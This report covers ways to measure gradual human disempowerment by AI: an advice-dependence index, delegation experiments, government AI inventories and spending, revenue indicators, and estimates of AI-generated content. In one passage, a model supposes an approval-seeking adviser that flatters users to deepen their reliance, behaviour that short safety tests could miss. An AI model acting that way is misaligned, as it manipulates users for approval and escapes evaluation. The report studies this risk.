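Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more favourably than average, for all three kinds of disempowerment. Ratings were below average where users had acted, or judged someone, in a way that did not reflect their own values, since these users often showed regret. Where users had adopted a false belief, ratings stayed above average, perhaps because they didn't know it was false. A company that trained its AI only to earn approval could therefore make the problem worse. In a test with 360 artificial prompts, a model that Anthropic uses to predict which answers people prefer did not noticeably push Claude towards or away from disempowering answers.

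### Measuring what advice costs a person

These ratings do not show how much worse off anyone is. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, offers a definition that would. He considers an AI system that can only give advice. A driver might ask it for directions, find that it is usually right, stop checking, and after a year be unable to work out the route alone. Oberman's index is

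$$\text{Dis}_t = V_{\text{alone}}(x_0) - \mathbb{E}[V_t],$$

where $V_{\text{alone}}(x_0)$ is the value that the person could have secured without any AI advice from their starting position $x_0$, and $\mathbb{E}[V_t]$ is the value they can expect to secure at time $t$, given how much they now rely on the advice. Both use the goals the person had at the start. A positive index means that the adviser has cost them something.

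Reliance, $\varepsilon$, is the fraction of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. In Oberman's simplest example, someone repeatedly chooses between a valued task worth 1 and an easy alternative worth 0. Alone, they would always choose the valued task. If the adviser always recommends the easy one, they get an average of $1-\varepsilon$ per round, so following the advice a fifth of the time lowers their average from 1 to 0.8.

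A fuller example shows how good advice affects the index. Suppose a freelance designer chooses one job a day and scores each day out of 100 by her own standards. At the start, she could average 60 without the AI. Early advice led her to drop a good client, so she would now average 54 without it. She follows the AI's advice on 30% of days, and the worst possible advice would result in a score of 0 for the day.

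| | Poor advice | Good advice |
|---|---|---|
| Average on days she follows the advice | 40 | 90 |
| What she secures overall | 0.7 × 54 + 0.3 × 40 = 49.8 | 0.7 × 54 + 0.3 × 90 = 64.8 |
| Index | 60 − 49.8 = 10.2 | 60 − 64.8 = −4.8 |

Oberman splits the index into parts. Her worse starting point lowers it by 6. Her reliance lowers it by another 16.2, because the worst possible adviser could now hold her to 0.7 × 54 = 37.8 instead of 54. The advice she actually receives adds back 12 points if it is poor and 27 if it is good. With good advice she is better off overall, but she can guarantee herself only 37.8, and the rest depends on the adviser staying good. If the supplier changed the system and she kept following it, she could lose heavily. This dependence is the part of the index closest to gradual disempowerment, and measuring her current satisfaction would not detect it.

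Oberman also works out when an adviser that seeks approval would try to make people rely on it more. He assumes that people who rely on it more rate its answers more highly. In his example, a flattering message lowers approval by 0.1 now, because it is slightly less useful, but raises reliance by 0.01, which adds 0.01 of approval in every later round. If each round counts 5% less than the one before, it takes 15 later rounds to make up for the initial loss. The adviser therefore has a reason to flatter only if its memory lasts at least 16 rounds, including the one with the flattering message. The numbers are arbitrary, but the result suggests that a safety test made of short conversations could miss behaviour that increases total approval only in long ones.

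Nobody has yet estimated the index for real users. The model leaves out people who use advice to form a better plan of their own, such as a driver who infers from a suggested turn that there is a traffic jam and picks another route. It also always compares people with what they could do at the start, although unassisted skill fades with disuse. That loss of skill makes delegation harder to reverse. The main practical problem is measuring what people could achieve on their own. Researchers would have to do this early, because it gets harder once nearly everyone has an adviser.

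### When delegation adds influence

Human influence could rise as people delegate more decisions to AI, if AI works like a lawyer or a navigation system. Someone who hires a lawyer hands over almost every decision about how to fight a case, usually to get more of what she wants. Drivers who use a navigation system reach more places with less trouble. Sharma and colleagues make the same point in *Who's in Charge?*, where they do not count it as disempowerment when a person forgets how to navigate by the stars but gains satellite navigation.

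Some usage data fit this view. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that researchers who spend their time setting the direction, while Claude handles the rest, each steer far more work than before. In the June Economic Index's survey of about 9,700 Claude users, those who delegated most were also the most optimistic about their pay, job security and the meaning of their work. The survey is weaker evidence because 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and because people can be pleased with help that makes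 them dependent.

Delegating to an AI is comparable to hiring a lawyer only if the conditions that make lawyers useful also apply: the client chooses the goal, the lawyer has a legal duty to her, and she can dismiss him and hire another. Two tenants might each let an AI agent negotiate their lease and tell it that they want a longer lease more than a lower rent. The first gets a longer lease, while the second gets the standard terms that the agent's supplier has agreed with landlords. Both tenants delegated to the same extent, but only the first influenced the result.

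Researchers could tell such cases apart with experiments:

1. **Change the goal.** Ask people what they want before they use the agent, or give similar users different goals, and see whether the outcomes differ accordingly. If every tenant gets the same lease, the agent is not carrying out their wishes.
2. **Plant an error.** Users who still have control should catch a bad proposal, at least when it matters to them.
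3. **Take the agent away for a month.** Slower work is to be expected. If users do worse than similar people who never had the agent, they have become dependent on it.
4. **Let people switch.** If they can move to another supplier and take their records with them, a bad agent has less power over them.

Tests on individuals can still miss effects on a group. The first tenant with a skilled AI agent may gain an advantage over her landlord and over other tenants who want the same flat. Once every tenant and landlord has an agent, these advantages may largely cancel out, and a tenant without one would do worse than before. An experiment that gave agents to only a few people in each city would show that delegation adds influence, even if tenants as a whole would gain little once everyone had an agent. To measure the effect on tenants as a whole, researchers would have to introduce agents throughout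 some cities but not others, and compare how closely the results matched what tenants in each city had wanted.

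## Government purchases of AI and the state's dependence on its citizens

Governments have to account for what they buy, so their purchase records could show which public functions they are handing to AI, how quickly, and which suppliers they depend on. Another concern is that a state may stop needing its citizens' work and taxes. Purchase records are much less useful for tracking this, and figures on where public revenue comes from are a better guide.

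### What contract records and inventories count

American contract records give the agency, the supplier, the sum and a short description of each purchase. Researchers usually find AI contracts by searching the descriptions. *The evolution of artificial intelligence (AI) spending by the U.S. government* (2024), by Larson, Denford and colleagues, used this method and found that the potential value of such contracts rose from $355 million to about $4.6 billion in a year. Potential value is the most a contract allows, and an agency may spend far less. In July 2025, for example, the Defense Department signed agreements with four AI companies, each with a ceiling of $200 million, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress.

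Inventories of "use cases", which are particular purposes such as summarising patients' records, come closer to showing what the AI does. Most federal agencies must publish a list every year under rules from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), whose 2025 memoranda M-25-21 and M-25-22 cover the use and purchase of AI. The 2025 inventory has 3,611 use cases, according to ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that this is 69% more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023. About half of the Justice Department's use cases are for law enforcement, and about half of the Social Security Administration's are for benefits and other services.

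Agencies classed 445 use cases, or 12.3%, as high-impact, meaning the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as people's rights or safety. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 215 of them, according to Government Executive (2026).

The growth figure exaggerates how fast agencies are adopting AI. NASA's count rose from 18 use cases to 425, but the agency told FedScoop that this was because it had started to report research uses (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Without NASA, the total grew by 51%. The total also includes projects that are not in use. Nearly 60% of the use cases with a known status were pilots or at an earlier stage, and agencies had retired about 9% of the whole list. Those retirements are evidence against a strict ratchet, in which agencies never drop an AI tool once they take it up. For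 example, Veterans Affairs dropped a tool that looked for signs of suicide risk in survey answers because the improvement was too small to justify the cost.

Under the UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, departments report more about each tool, including how often staff use it, how people review its output and how someone affected can appeal. But coverage is poor, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, in *Use of AI in Government* (2025), counted only 33 published records in January 2025, almost a year after the government had made the standard mandatory for central departments. A steep rise from so few records could simply mean that departments were publishing overdue ones.

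### What the inventories leave out

The share of high-impact cases fell from 16.5% in 2024 to 12.3% in 2025, but the definition also changed. The Biden administration counted AI that could "control or significantly influence" an outcome, while the Trump administration counts only AI that is a principal basis for one. Brookings matched more than 1,000 use cases across the two years and found 32 that had lost the label, including nine law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department. The most common reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Agencies also apply the test differently, with Immigration and Customs Enforcement using it to exclude tools similar to ones that Customs and Border Protection labelled high-impact.

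This definition is poorly suited to tracking gradual disempowerment. An agency can leave a system out of the high-impact count even if its officials sign whatever the system recommends, so the count could fall as officials relied more on AI.

Routine uses are also barely visible in the inventory. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies report 20 common uses collectively, including drafting documents, summarising long reports and writing code. Like the surveys of firms, these entries do not show how much an agency uses AI. By the end of 2025, more than three-quarters of the largest agencies had given at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees, according to an OMB official quoted by FedScoop. The inventory also leaves out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. GAO's auditors saw a Pentagon list of more than 200 AI activities,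 but that list is classified.

Audits have found gaps even in what agencies must report:

- In 2023, GAO found that 5 of the 20 inventories it examined were comprehensive and 15 had incomplete or inaccurate data.
- The Small Business Administration published no inventory from 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*.
- The tax agency, the IRS, publicly listed 49 use cases in December 2024 but had 107 in its internal inventory, as GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports. The rules allow agencies to withhold some. But even the internal list omitted several AI tools that contractors supplied to help build criminal cases, and one system for spotting insider threats appeared more than two years after work on it began.
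- More than 85% of the high-impact systems in use in 2025 lacked some of the required information about how the agency was managing the risks, according to Brookings.

A rising count could mean more AI or better reporting. The IRS total grew from 10 in 2022 to 126 in 2025, partly because staff kept finding AI that the agency already had.

### Why spending is a poor measure of dependence

In August 2025, OpenAI offered federal agencies a year of ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency (Government Executive, 2025). The offer was part of OneGov, a programme in which the General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates prices for the whole government. Google offered Gemini at $0.47 per agency, and xAI offered Grok at $0.42. If all 41 agencies in the Brookings count had bought ChatGPT for $1 each, the total in the contract records would have been $41.

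GSA says its AI agreements have saved about $1.4 billion and expanded access for roughly 3.5 million employees, or about $400 per employee. The savings figure is closer to the scale of what agencies received, though they would probably have bought much less at full price.

Some of these offers have since ended. GSA now lists ChatGPT at a 50% discount on usage and Claude at 40%. Gemini stays at $0.47 until February 2027, an extension reported in November (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). Claude's new terms have no minimum purchase (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). An agency that moves from a nominal price to paying for usage will record far higher spending even if its staff use AI as before.

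Imagine an agency that decides a million benefit claims a year. In the first year it uses a specialised AI system that costs $6 million and helps with a fifth of the claims. In the second year it switches to a chatbot offered for $1, which drafts nearly all the decisions. In the third year the offer ends, and the agency pays 10 cents a claim.

| Year | Recorded AI spending | Claims decided with AI |
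|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6,000,000 | 200,000 |
| 2 | $1 | 900,000 |
| 3 | $90,000 | 900,000 |

Spending falls almost to zero between the first and second years, while the use of AI more than quadruples. Spending then rises 90,000-fold by the third year, with no change in the use of AI.

Suppliers also add AI to ordinary software. GSA bought a program for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor included a chatbot that GSA had not asked for. A search of contract records for AI could easily miss the chatbot. Officials at all five agencies that GAO interviewed said that AI costs were hard to understand. Federal AI spending can also jump because of one vendor's pricing. The Army rejected a proposal to license AI for combat vehicles at around $300,000 per vehicle per year, which would have added more than $500 million a year to the total.

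The price is also a poor measure of how hard it would be to leave a supplier. A chatbot that costs $1 could be very hard to give up if staff have built all their procedures around it. Outside contractors helped to develop 72% of the systems in use whose origin Brookings could determine. An agency may have to replace one of these systems at short notice for political reasons. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label it had never before given to an American company. Under OMB's purchasing rules, agencies should include contract terms against lock-in, but agencies in a hurry often use existing contracts. Emergency-management officials who did this told GAO that it limited the AI terms they could add.

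### Counts that would reveal more

OMB asks whether people can appeal against a high-impact system's output. It does not ask how many decisions the system affects, how many a person reviews, how many appeals succeed or what the system costs. Five counts would be more informative:

1. The number of decisions about individuals that AI makes or recommends, whatever the agency paid for it.
2. The share of those decisions that a person reviews, and how often the review changes the result.
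3. The number of successful appeals, compared with the number of wrong decisions.
4. The time an agency needs to switch suppliers, which it could find out by running a month of real cases through a second system.
5. Whether staff could still do the work without AI, which a yearly drill on a sample of cases would show.

The success rate of appeals doesn't show how many wrongful refusals go uncorrected, so it is essential to compare successful appeals with an estimate of all wrongful refusals. Suppose an agency refuses 100,000 claims, 2,000 people appeal and 800 of them win, a success rate of 40%. If experts recheck a random sample of refusals and find that 5% were wrong, the agency made about 5,000 mistakes and appeals corrected only about 16% of them.

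The fourth and fifth counts measure dependence most directly. GSA has made switching easier by building USAi, a platform that lets agencies use models from several companies. The fifth count might look worse at the IRS, where one research group lost 63 employees who had worked on AI full-time or part-time. Without people who understand a system, an agency will struggle to run, check or replace it.

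### The rentier-state argument

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states extended education and political rights partly because they needed skilled workers, taxpayers and willing soldiers. They give the rentier state as an example of a state that needs its citizens less, because it lives largely on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing them. People who pay little tax have less reason to demand a say in government spending, and the government can use its income to buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. If governments came to rely on taxes from AI companies, ordinary citizens might lose bargaining power in the same way.

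The evidence from oil is mixed. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after adjusting for income and other differences. *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (Haber and Menaldo, 2011) objected that such comparisons can mistake the effect of a country's history for the effect of oil. For example, a kingdom that was already autocratic when it struck oil could make it look as if oil had hindered democracy. Haber and Menaldo followed countries over long periods, with data going back to 1800, and tested whether each became less democratic as it came to rely more on natural resources. They found no such pattern, and in many tests greater reliance went with more democracy.

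Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change* that the effect depends on who gets the money. Until the 1970s, foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries. After governments gained control of it, oil wealth did make autocracies less likely to become democratic. This plausibly explains the earlier null result, but it also narrows the theory. The finding is weaker evidence that an established democracy would decay, and Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

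An experiment supports one step of the argument, that taxing people can lead them to demand more from the state. In Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the provincial government sent tax collectors to randomly chosen neighbourhoods. Weigel (2020), in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, found that people there became about 5 percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting with the government or submit an evaluation of the government. The experiment doesn't show that they would demand less if the taxes stopped, or that the state would give them what they asked for.

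AI differs from oil in ways that make the comparison uncertain. An oil state still needs people as soldiers, police and clerks, while a state with capable enough AI might not, so its citizens could lose even more bargaining power. But a government benefits from AI profits only if it can tax them. A European country whose firms rent American models could lose tax revenue from work and gain little from AI. It would then be short of money, unlike a rentier state.

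### The share of revenue that comes from taxing work

If the argument is right, one figure to watch is the share of public revenue that comes from taxing work. With taxes on labour, capital and consumption only, it is

$$\Lambda = \frac{\tau_L s_L}{\tau_L s_L + \tau_K(1-s_L) + \tau_C\,c},$$

where $s_L$ is the labour share, $c$ is private consumption as a share of the economy's output, and $\tau_L$, $\tau_K$ and $\tau_C$ are the average tax rates on labour income, capital income and consumption.

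*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures needed to calculate $\Lambda$ for the European Union in 2023. Labour income was 51.9% of output, and governments taxed it at 37.0% and capital income at 19.6%. The three taxes raised about 19%, 9% and 16% of output, so $\Lambda$ was about 43%.

Bastani and colleagues model what happens to government budgets when machines, including AI, take over tasks from people. Each newly automated task initially costs 20% less than before. In their main scenario, the share of tasks that machines do rises by 5 percentage points in the private sector and 2.5 points in public services such as schools and hospitals, and output grows by 12%. The labour share falls by about 4.5 points, which lowers $\Lambda$ to about 40%. Because wages rise by nearly 3%, governments collect more from workers than before, but this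 revenue makes up a smaller part of their budgets.

The effect on the deficit depends on what governments do with the growth. If they expand public services to match what people want as they get richer, the deficit rises by 0.87% of output, because income has shifted to capital, which governments tax less. If they keep services at their old level, the deficit falls by 1.54% of output, though it can rise even then if foreigners own the machines. These are scenarios, not forecasts, and the model assumes that everyone who loses a task finds other work.

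The model also shows that $\Lambda$ can change with tax rates even when firms' need for workers stays the same. A government could close the gap of 0.87% by raising the tax rate on labour by about 1.8 points, which would put $\Lambda$ at 41%, or by raising the rate on capital by about 1.7 points, which would put it at 39%. This is a weakness in the indicator, because a government could keep $\Lambda$ steady for years by taxing a shrinking group of workers ever more heavily.

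Other errors are likely. A stock-market boom can raise revenue from capital for a few years and cause a false alarm, as can a reform that replaces payroll taxes with consumption taxes. Like the labour share, $\Lambda$ could also stay high because of a few very well-paid people, so statisticians should also publish the share that comes from the lower-paid 90% of workers. Revenue from consumption taxes is ambiguous because some of it can be money that the state itself paid out. For example, a state could tax AI companies, pay someone €1,000 and get €164 back when they spend it.

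### Whether citizens can follow the law

Kulveit and colleagues propose the complexity of legislation as one of several political indicators. Researchers can measure it by the length of the laws, the number of references between them, or the difficulty of their sentences.

Laws were getting longer well before AI could draft them. *Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law* (Katz, Coupette and colleagues, 2020) analysed American and German federal legislation over about 25 years, up to 2018, and found large increases in its size and in the links between rules. The main cause was the growth of the welfare state and of the tax system that funds it, so much of the added complexity came from laws that gave people benefits. To detect an effect of AI with this indicator, researchers would have to show that complexity was growing faster than the earlier trend.

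Length and readability can also change separately. Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2024), in *So Much for Plain Language*, compared every law Congress passed over several decades with other kinds of English writing. The laws had more of the features that make text hard to understand, such as clauses inside other clauses. Most of these features had not become much less common since the government began trying to write more plainly about 50 years ago. So the law was already hard for citizens to read when people wrote all of it.

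AI could make a complicated law easier to follow. A tenant who would never read an 80-page housing act can ask a chatbot whether her landlord may keep the deposit. She understands her rights better, but depends on the chatbot to be right. Even a very simple law can leave people unable to tell what they are entitled to. If a law says only that "the agency shall assess claims using the best available system", a claimant would not learn from it why the agency rejected her claim. A more direct measure would be to give a random sample of people a realistic problem, ask them what the law entitles them to, with and without help from AI, and repeat the test every few years.

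### When AI makes the state more responsive

Government AI can also help the state serve people better, and there is some evidence that it does. During the pandemic, Togo used satellite images and mobile-phone records to decide who should get emergency cash. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) found that this method wrongly excluded 4% to 21% fewer people than the area-based options the government had considered. It would have wrongly excluded 9% to 35% more than methods based on a full register of households, but Togo had no such register.

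American evidence is thinner. Facial recognition has shortened airport queues, but in a survey of more than 13,000 travellers, opinions of the security agency improved because staff communicated better, according to Brookings. Brookings also points to failures in the Netherlands and Australia that caused serious financial and psychological harm. The Dutch scandal helped bring down the government, so politicians there could still lose office over what an automated system had done.

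It also matters whose wishes the state responds to. FedScoop reports that one American agency uses AI to find grants and job descriptions that conflict with the president's orders against diversity programmes. Voters who wanted those orders may see them carried out sooner, which strengthens explicit control. But officials have fewer chances to question or delay an order, and that removes a check on whoever is in power.

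People can get better services without gaining influence. The people in Togo who received money were better off, but that doesn't show that they could have changed how the system chose them. Researchers could test influence by measuring how long an agency takes to change its decisions after citizens or courts demand it, such as when a legislature raises a benefit or a judge bans a certain kind of evidence. An agency that updates its AI system overnight would be more responsive than one that has to retrain thousands of clerks, but one that has to wait a year for its supplier to make the change would be less responsive.

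## Provenance and the share of content made by AI

Voters and officials act on their beliefs and desires, many of which come from what they read, hear and watch. Kulveit and colleagues argue that culture has served people fairly well partly because it depended on them. People had to write every song, sermon and news story, and an idea survived only if other people thought it worth repeating. If AI makes most of this material, and selects and passes on much of it, ideas could spread because they keep people watching or suit a supplier, and people would have less say in the ideas they share.

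The share of content that AI makes is only an indirect indicator of cultural influence, because audiences can still ignore what they dislike, AI models learned to write from people, and human-run studios and newspapers also chase attention. To estimate that share, researchers need provenance, which is recorded or inferred information about how a piece of content came about and who or what made it.

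### Signatures, watermarks and detectors

Some cameras and programs attach a signed record to each file they produce. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, and the records are called Content Credentials. The software lists the camera or AI model that made the file and any later edits, computes a short fingerprint of the content, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since.

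A valid signature doesn't prove that the record is true. Someone could photograph a screen showing an AI image, and the camera would sign the result as an ordinary photograph. More often the record gets lost, because a screenshot doesn't copy it and many websites strip it from uploads. A file without a record could come from an old camera, an AI model that doesn't sign its output, or a signed file that has lost its record.

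A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive a screenshot. Google DeepMind's SynthID adds patterns to images, video and sound that people don't notice, and marks text by slightly changing how the model chooses words. In a simplified version, a secret key sorts the possible next words into two equal groups at each step, and the model favours the first group. An unmarked text of 200 words would have about 100 from the first group, give or take 7. A marked text might have 130, a count that fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts would reach.

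The checker needs the text and the key, and gets an estimate of how likely the text is to contain the watermark. Short texts give too little evidence. If 13 of 20 words come from the first group, the proportion is the same as in the 200-word example, but about one in eight unmarked posts of that length would score at least as high. Rewording also weakens the watermark. If someone replaces half of the 200 words, the count falls to about 115 at best, which is weak evidence. One company's key can't be used to detect a watermark in another company's output, and people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can leave the watermark out.

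Detectors work without any help from whoever made the content. They score how closely a finished text or recording resembles known AI output, and researchers count everything above some threshold as AI-made. Their accuracy varies widely with the material. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) set a detector called Open Pangram to flag 1% of the human-written texts in test collections. It flagged 4.5% of English web pages from before 2022, when there was hardly any AI text, and 28.5% of pages that combined English with another language.

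Detectors are better suited to estimating how much of a collection AI wrote than to judging whether one author used it. If AI had written 10% of all stories, and a detector caught 85% of those and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, about a third of its flags would be wrong. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it, and the author denies using AI.

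### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

Two numbers describe a detector's accuracy. Sensitivity is the fraction of AI-made items that it flags, and specificity is the fraction of human-made items that it correctly leaves alone. If the true share of AI-made items is $\theta$, the flagged share is

$$q = \theta \times \text{sensitivity} + (1-\theta)(1 - \text{specificity}).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives

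$$\theta = \frac{q + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

Suppose a detector with 85% sensitivity flags 12% of articles as made by AI. If its specificity is 99%, the true share of AI-made articles is 0.11/0.84, or about 13%. If its specificity is 95%, the true share is 0.07/0.80, or about 9%. At 88%, all the flags could be false alarms. Few researchers know a detector's specificity on their own material to within a few points, so their estimates are very uncertain when the true share is low.

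A change in accuracy can also look like a trend:

| | True share | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10% | 85% | 99% | 9.4% |
| Second year, more false alarms | 10% | 85% | 95% | 13.0% |
| Second year, new models harder to spot | 14% | 60% | 99% | 9.3% |

In the second row, AI content seems to have grown by more than a third, although its real share has not changed. This could happen if people started to write more like AI. In the third row, real growth of two-fifths does not show up in the measurement. Correcting every year's figure with the first year's accuracy would not help, because the formula would turn the 13.0% into an estimate of about 14%.

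Visokay and colleagues' estimate of how much of the web contains AI text depends on how they assume the detectors' accuracy has changed. They measured false alarms on 30 snapshots of the web from before 2022 and assumed that accuracy had changed only once since then. On that assumption, 23.6% of pages contained AI-written or AI-edited text in August 2026 (95% credible interval 22.9% to 24.4%). Assuming no change gave 27.7%, but that model fitted the data much worse. In a smaller pilot, they let the false-alarm rate drift gradually, and the estimate ranged from 9% to 22% depending on how fast the rate could drift. They could not tell from the pilot data which kind of change was right. The published interval is therefore narrow only because of the assumption about accuracy.

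### Estimates by type of content

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) covers 186,507 articles published online by 1,528 American papers between June and September 2025. A commercial version of the detector Pangram labelled 9.1% of them as wholly or partly AI-generated. The share was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones. An outside test put the detector's false alarm rate at 0.08%, and if that rate holds for these articles, false alarms hardly affect the 9.1% figure. The team included staff of the detector's maker, but a rival detector agreed with Pangram on 88% of a test set of 1,000 articles. The team checked 200 flagged articles by hand, and only seven disclosed the use of AI.

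Studies of scientific writing often count words instead. Kobak and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, looked for words that had suddenly become more common in the PubMed database than earlier trends predicted. They estimated that AI had helped with at least 13.5% of the abstracts published in 2024. A follow-up, *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026), shows how one word can set a minimum. By the old trend, "these" should have appeared in 33% of abstracts in December 2025, but it appeared in 50%. Even if AI used the word in every abstract it touched, it must have touched at least

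$$\frac{0.50 - 0.33}{1 - 0.33} \approx 25\%$$

of them. The true share is probably higher, because AI doesn't use "these" every time. As its title says, the paper concludes that most biomedical publications now show signs of AI help, which includes light editing of text that a person wrote.

Word counts go out of date as models and writers change. *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?* (2026) tracked words associated with LLMs in abstracts from the publisher MDPI. The share of abstracts containing "crucial" rose from 3.5% in 2022 to 9.9% in 2024, then fell to 7.9% in 2025. The share containing "enhance" kept rising, from 8.9% in 2024 to 11.6% in 2025. A researcher who relied on "crucial" might conclude that scientists were using AI less. The choice of words also affects estimates of how much text is AI-assisted. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted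 text in scholarly writing* (2025) used a different set of words and got noticeably lower figures for abstracts than Kobak and colleagues.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, applied a related method to texts from up to September 2024. The method estimates the AI share of a whole collection from its word frequencies, without labelling individual documents. They attributed to AI up to 24% of the text in 537,413 corporate press releases, nearly 14% in 15,919 United Nations press releases, and about 18% in consumers' complaints about financial services. These figures are now more than two years old, so they are a poor guide to the present level.

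Estimates of the share of web pages made by AI range from a tenth to a half, mostly because they count different pages. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled English pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that Visokay and colleagues also used. Graphite, a marketing firm, instead estimated the share among newly published articles, as Search Engine Journal reported.

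| Source | What it counted | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages in any language with at least 500 characters of text, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | The English-only pages among these | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, early 2026 | 50% |

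The 10% includes many pages older than ChatGPT, so it rises slowly even if AI writes much of what is new. The 35% is closer to a measure of new writing. But only 10% to 15% of pages carried a date, according to the methodology of Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, and these pages may not be typical. Neither figure corrects for detector errors. Visokay and colleagues calculate that the detector would flag roughly 13% to 19% if they counted all English pages, including those with little text. That closes only part of the gap with the 10%.

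These sources also disagree about the recent trend. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the share of all pages with AI text rose by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. But they note that Graphite's estimate of the AI share of new articles was roughly level from early 2025 to early 2026. Both could be right, because the share of all pages keeps rising for years after the share of new pages levels off, as new pages replace or outnumber old ones. Anyone tracking only the share of all pages would therefore notice the levelling-off late.

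### What people read and hear

AI can make most of the new content on a service while people mostly consume something else. Deezer, a French music-streaming company, received nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in October 2026, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. These tracks accounted for only 1% to 3% of streams, according to the company's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). Deezer also found that up to 85% of streams of these tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning that bots played them to collect royalties. If AI tracks get 2% of streams and bots account for 85% of those, real listeners' plays of AI tracks make up about 0.3% of all streams.

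AI tracks' share of streams on Deezer is low but has grown faster than their share of uploads. In November 2025, they made up 34% of uploads and about 0.5% of streams, according to Music In Africa's *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer*. The streaming share has therefore at least doubled in a year, though bots may explain much of the increase. The share is low partly because Deezer keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. It might be much higher on a service that recommended them.

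According to figures Deezer published in November 2026, nearly 57% of more than 53,000 people who had just joined from other services already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their libraries (Wendel, 2026, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey*). In a separate survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. Together, these results suggest that listeners often don't know what they are hearing. The figures don't show that people hear much AI music, though. If one saved track in a thousand were AI-made, and those tracks were spread randomly across libraries, about 57% of people with 850 saved tracks would have at least one. Deezer also sells its detection technology, so it benefits when other companies worry about AI music.

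On the web, AI text is rarest on the sites that other sites link to most. Visokay and colleagues sorted sites by PageRank, a score for how likely someone following links at random is to land on a site. AI text appeared on 11.6% of pages in the top group, which includes Wikimedia and the European Union's site, and on 27.5% of pages in the bottom group, which is mostly sites for small businesses, local organisations and individuals. Over the period from 2019, the top group held about 4% of pages but 30% of the total PageRank score, so weighting pages by likely visits would lower the overall figure. But links are only a rough guide to visits, and the archive leaves out most social media.

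Counts of published pages can also understate how much AI text people read. In February 2026, 60% of American adults said they read the AI summaries above search results at least sometimes (Pew Research Center, *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries*). Archives of web pages don't include these summaries or chatbot answers, because search engines and chatbots write them on request. Someone who asks a chatbot about the news every morning could read more AI text than human text, even if every newspaper employed only human writers.

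A better indicator would be the share of people's reading, listening and viewing time that goes to AI-made material. Researchers could measure this by recording what volunteers see and hear for a week, including summaries and chats, though people who agree to that may differ from everyone else.

### What the marking laws would add

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of generative AI to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can recognise them. The act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), by the law firm Goodwin, explains that an amending regulation postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 but did not change the substance of the transparency duties. Suppliers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty, according to Usercentrics'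 *The EU AI Act Deal*, so it now covers both old and new systems.

The *California AI Transparency Act* took effect on the same day in August, seven months later than first planned. It requires companies whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users to offer a free tool that checks whether their own system made an image, video or sound recording. This requirement does not cover text. Large online platforms must start checking content for provenance data in January 2027, and makers of cameras and other recording devices will have their own duties in 2028.

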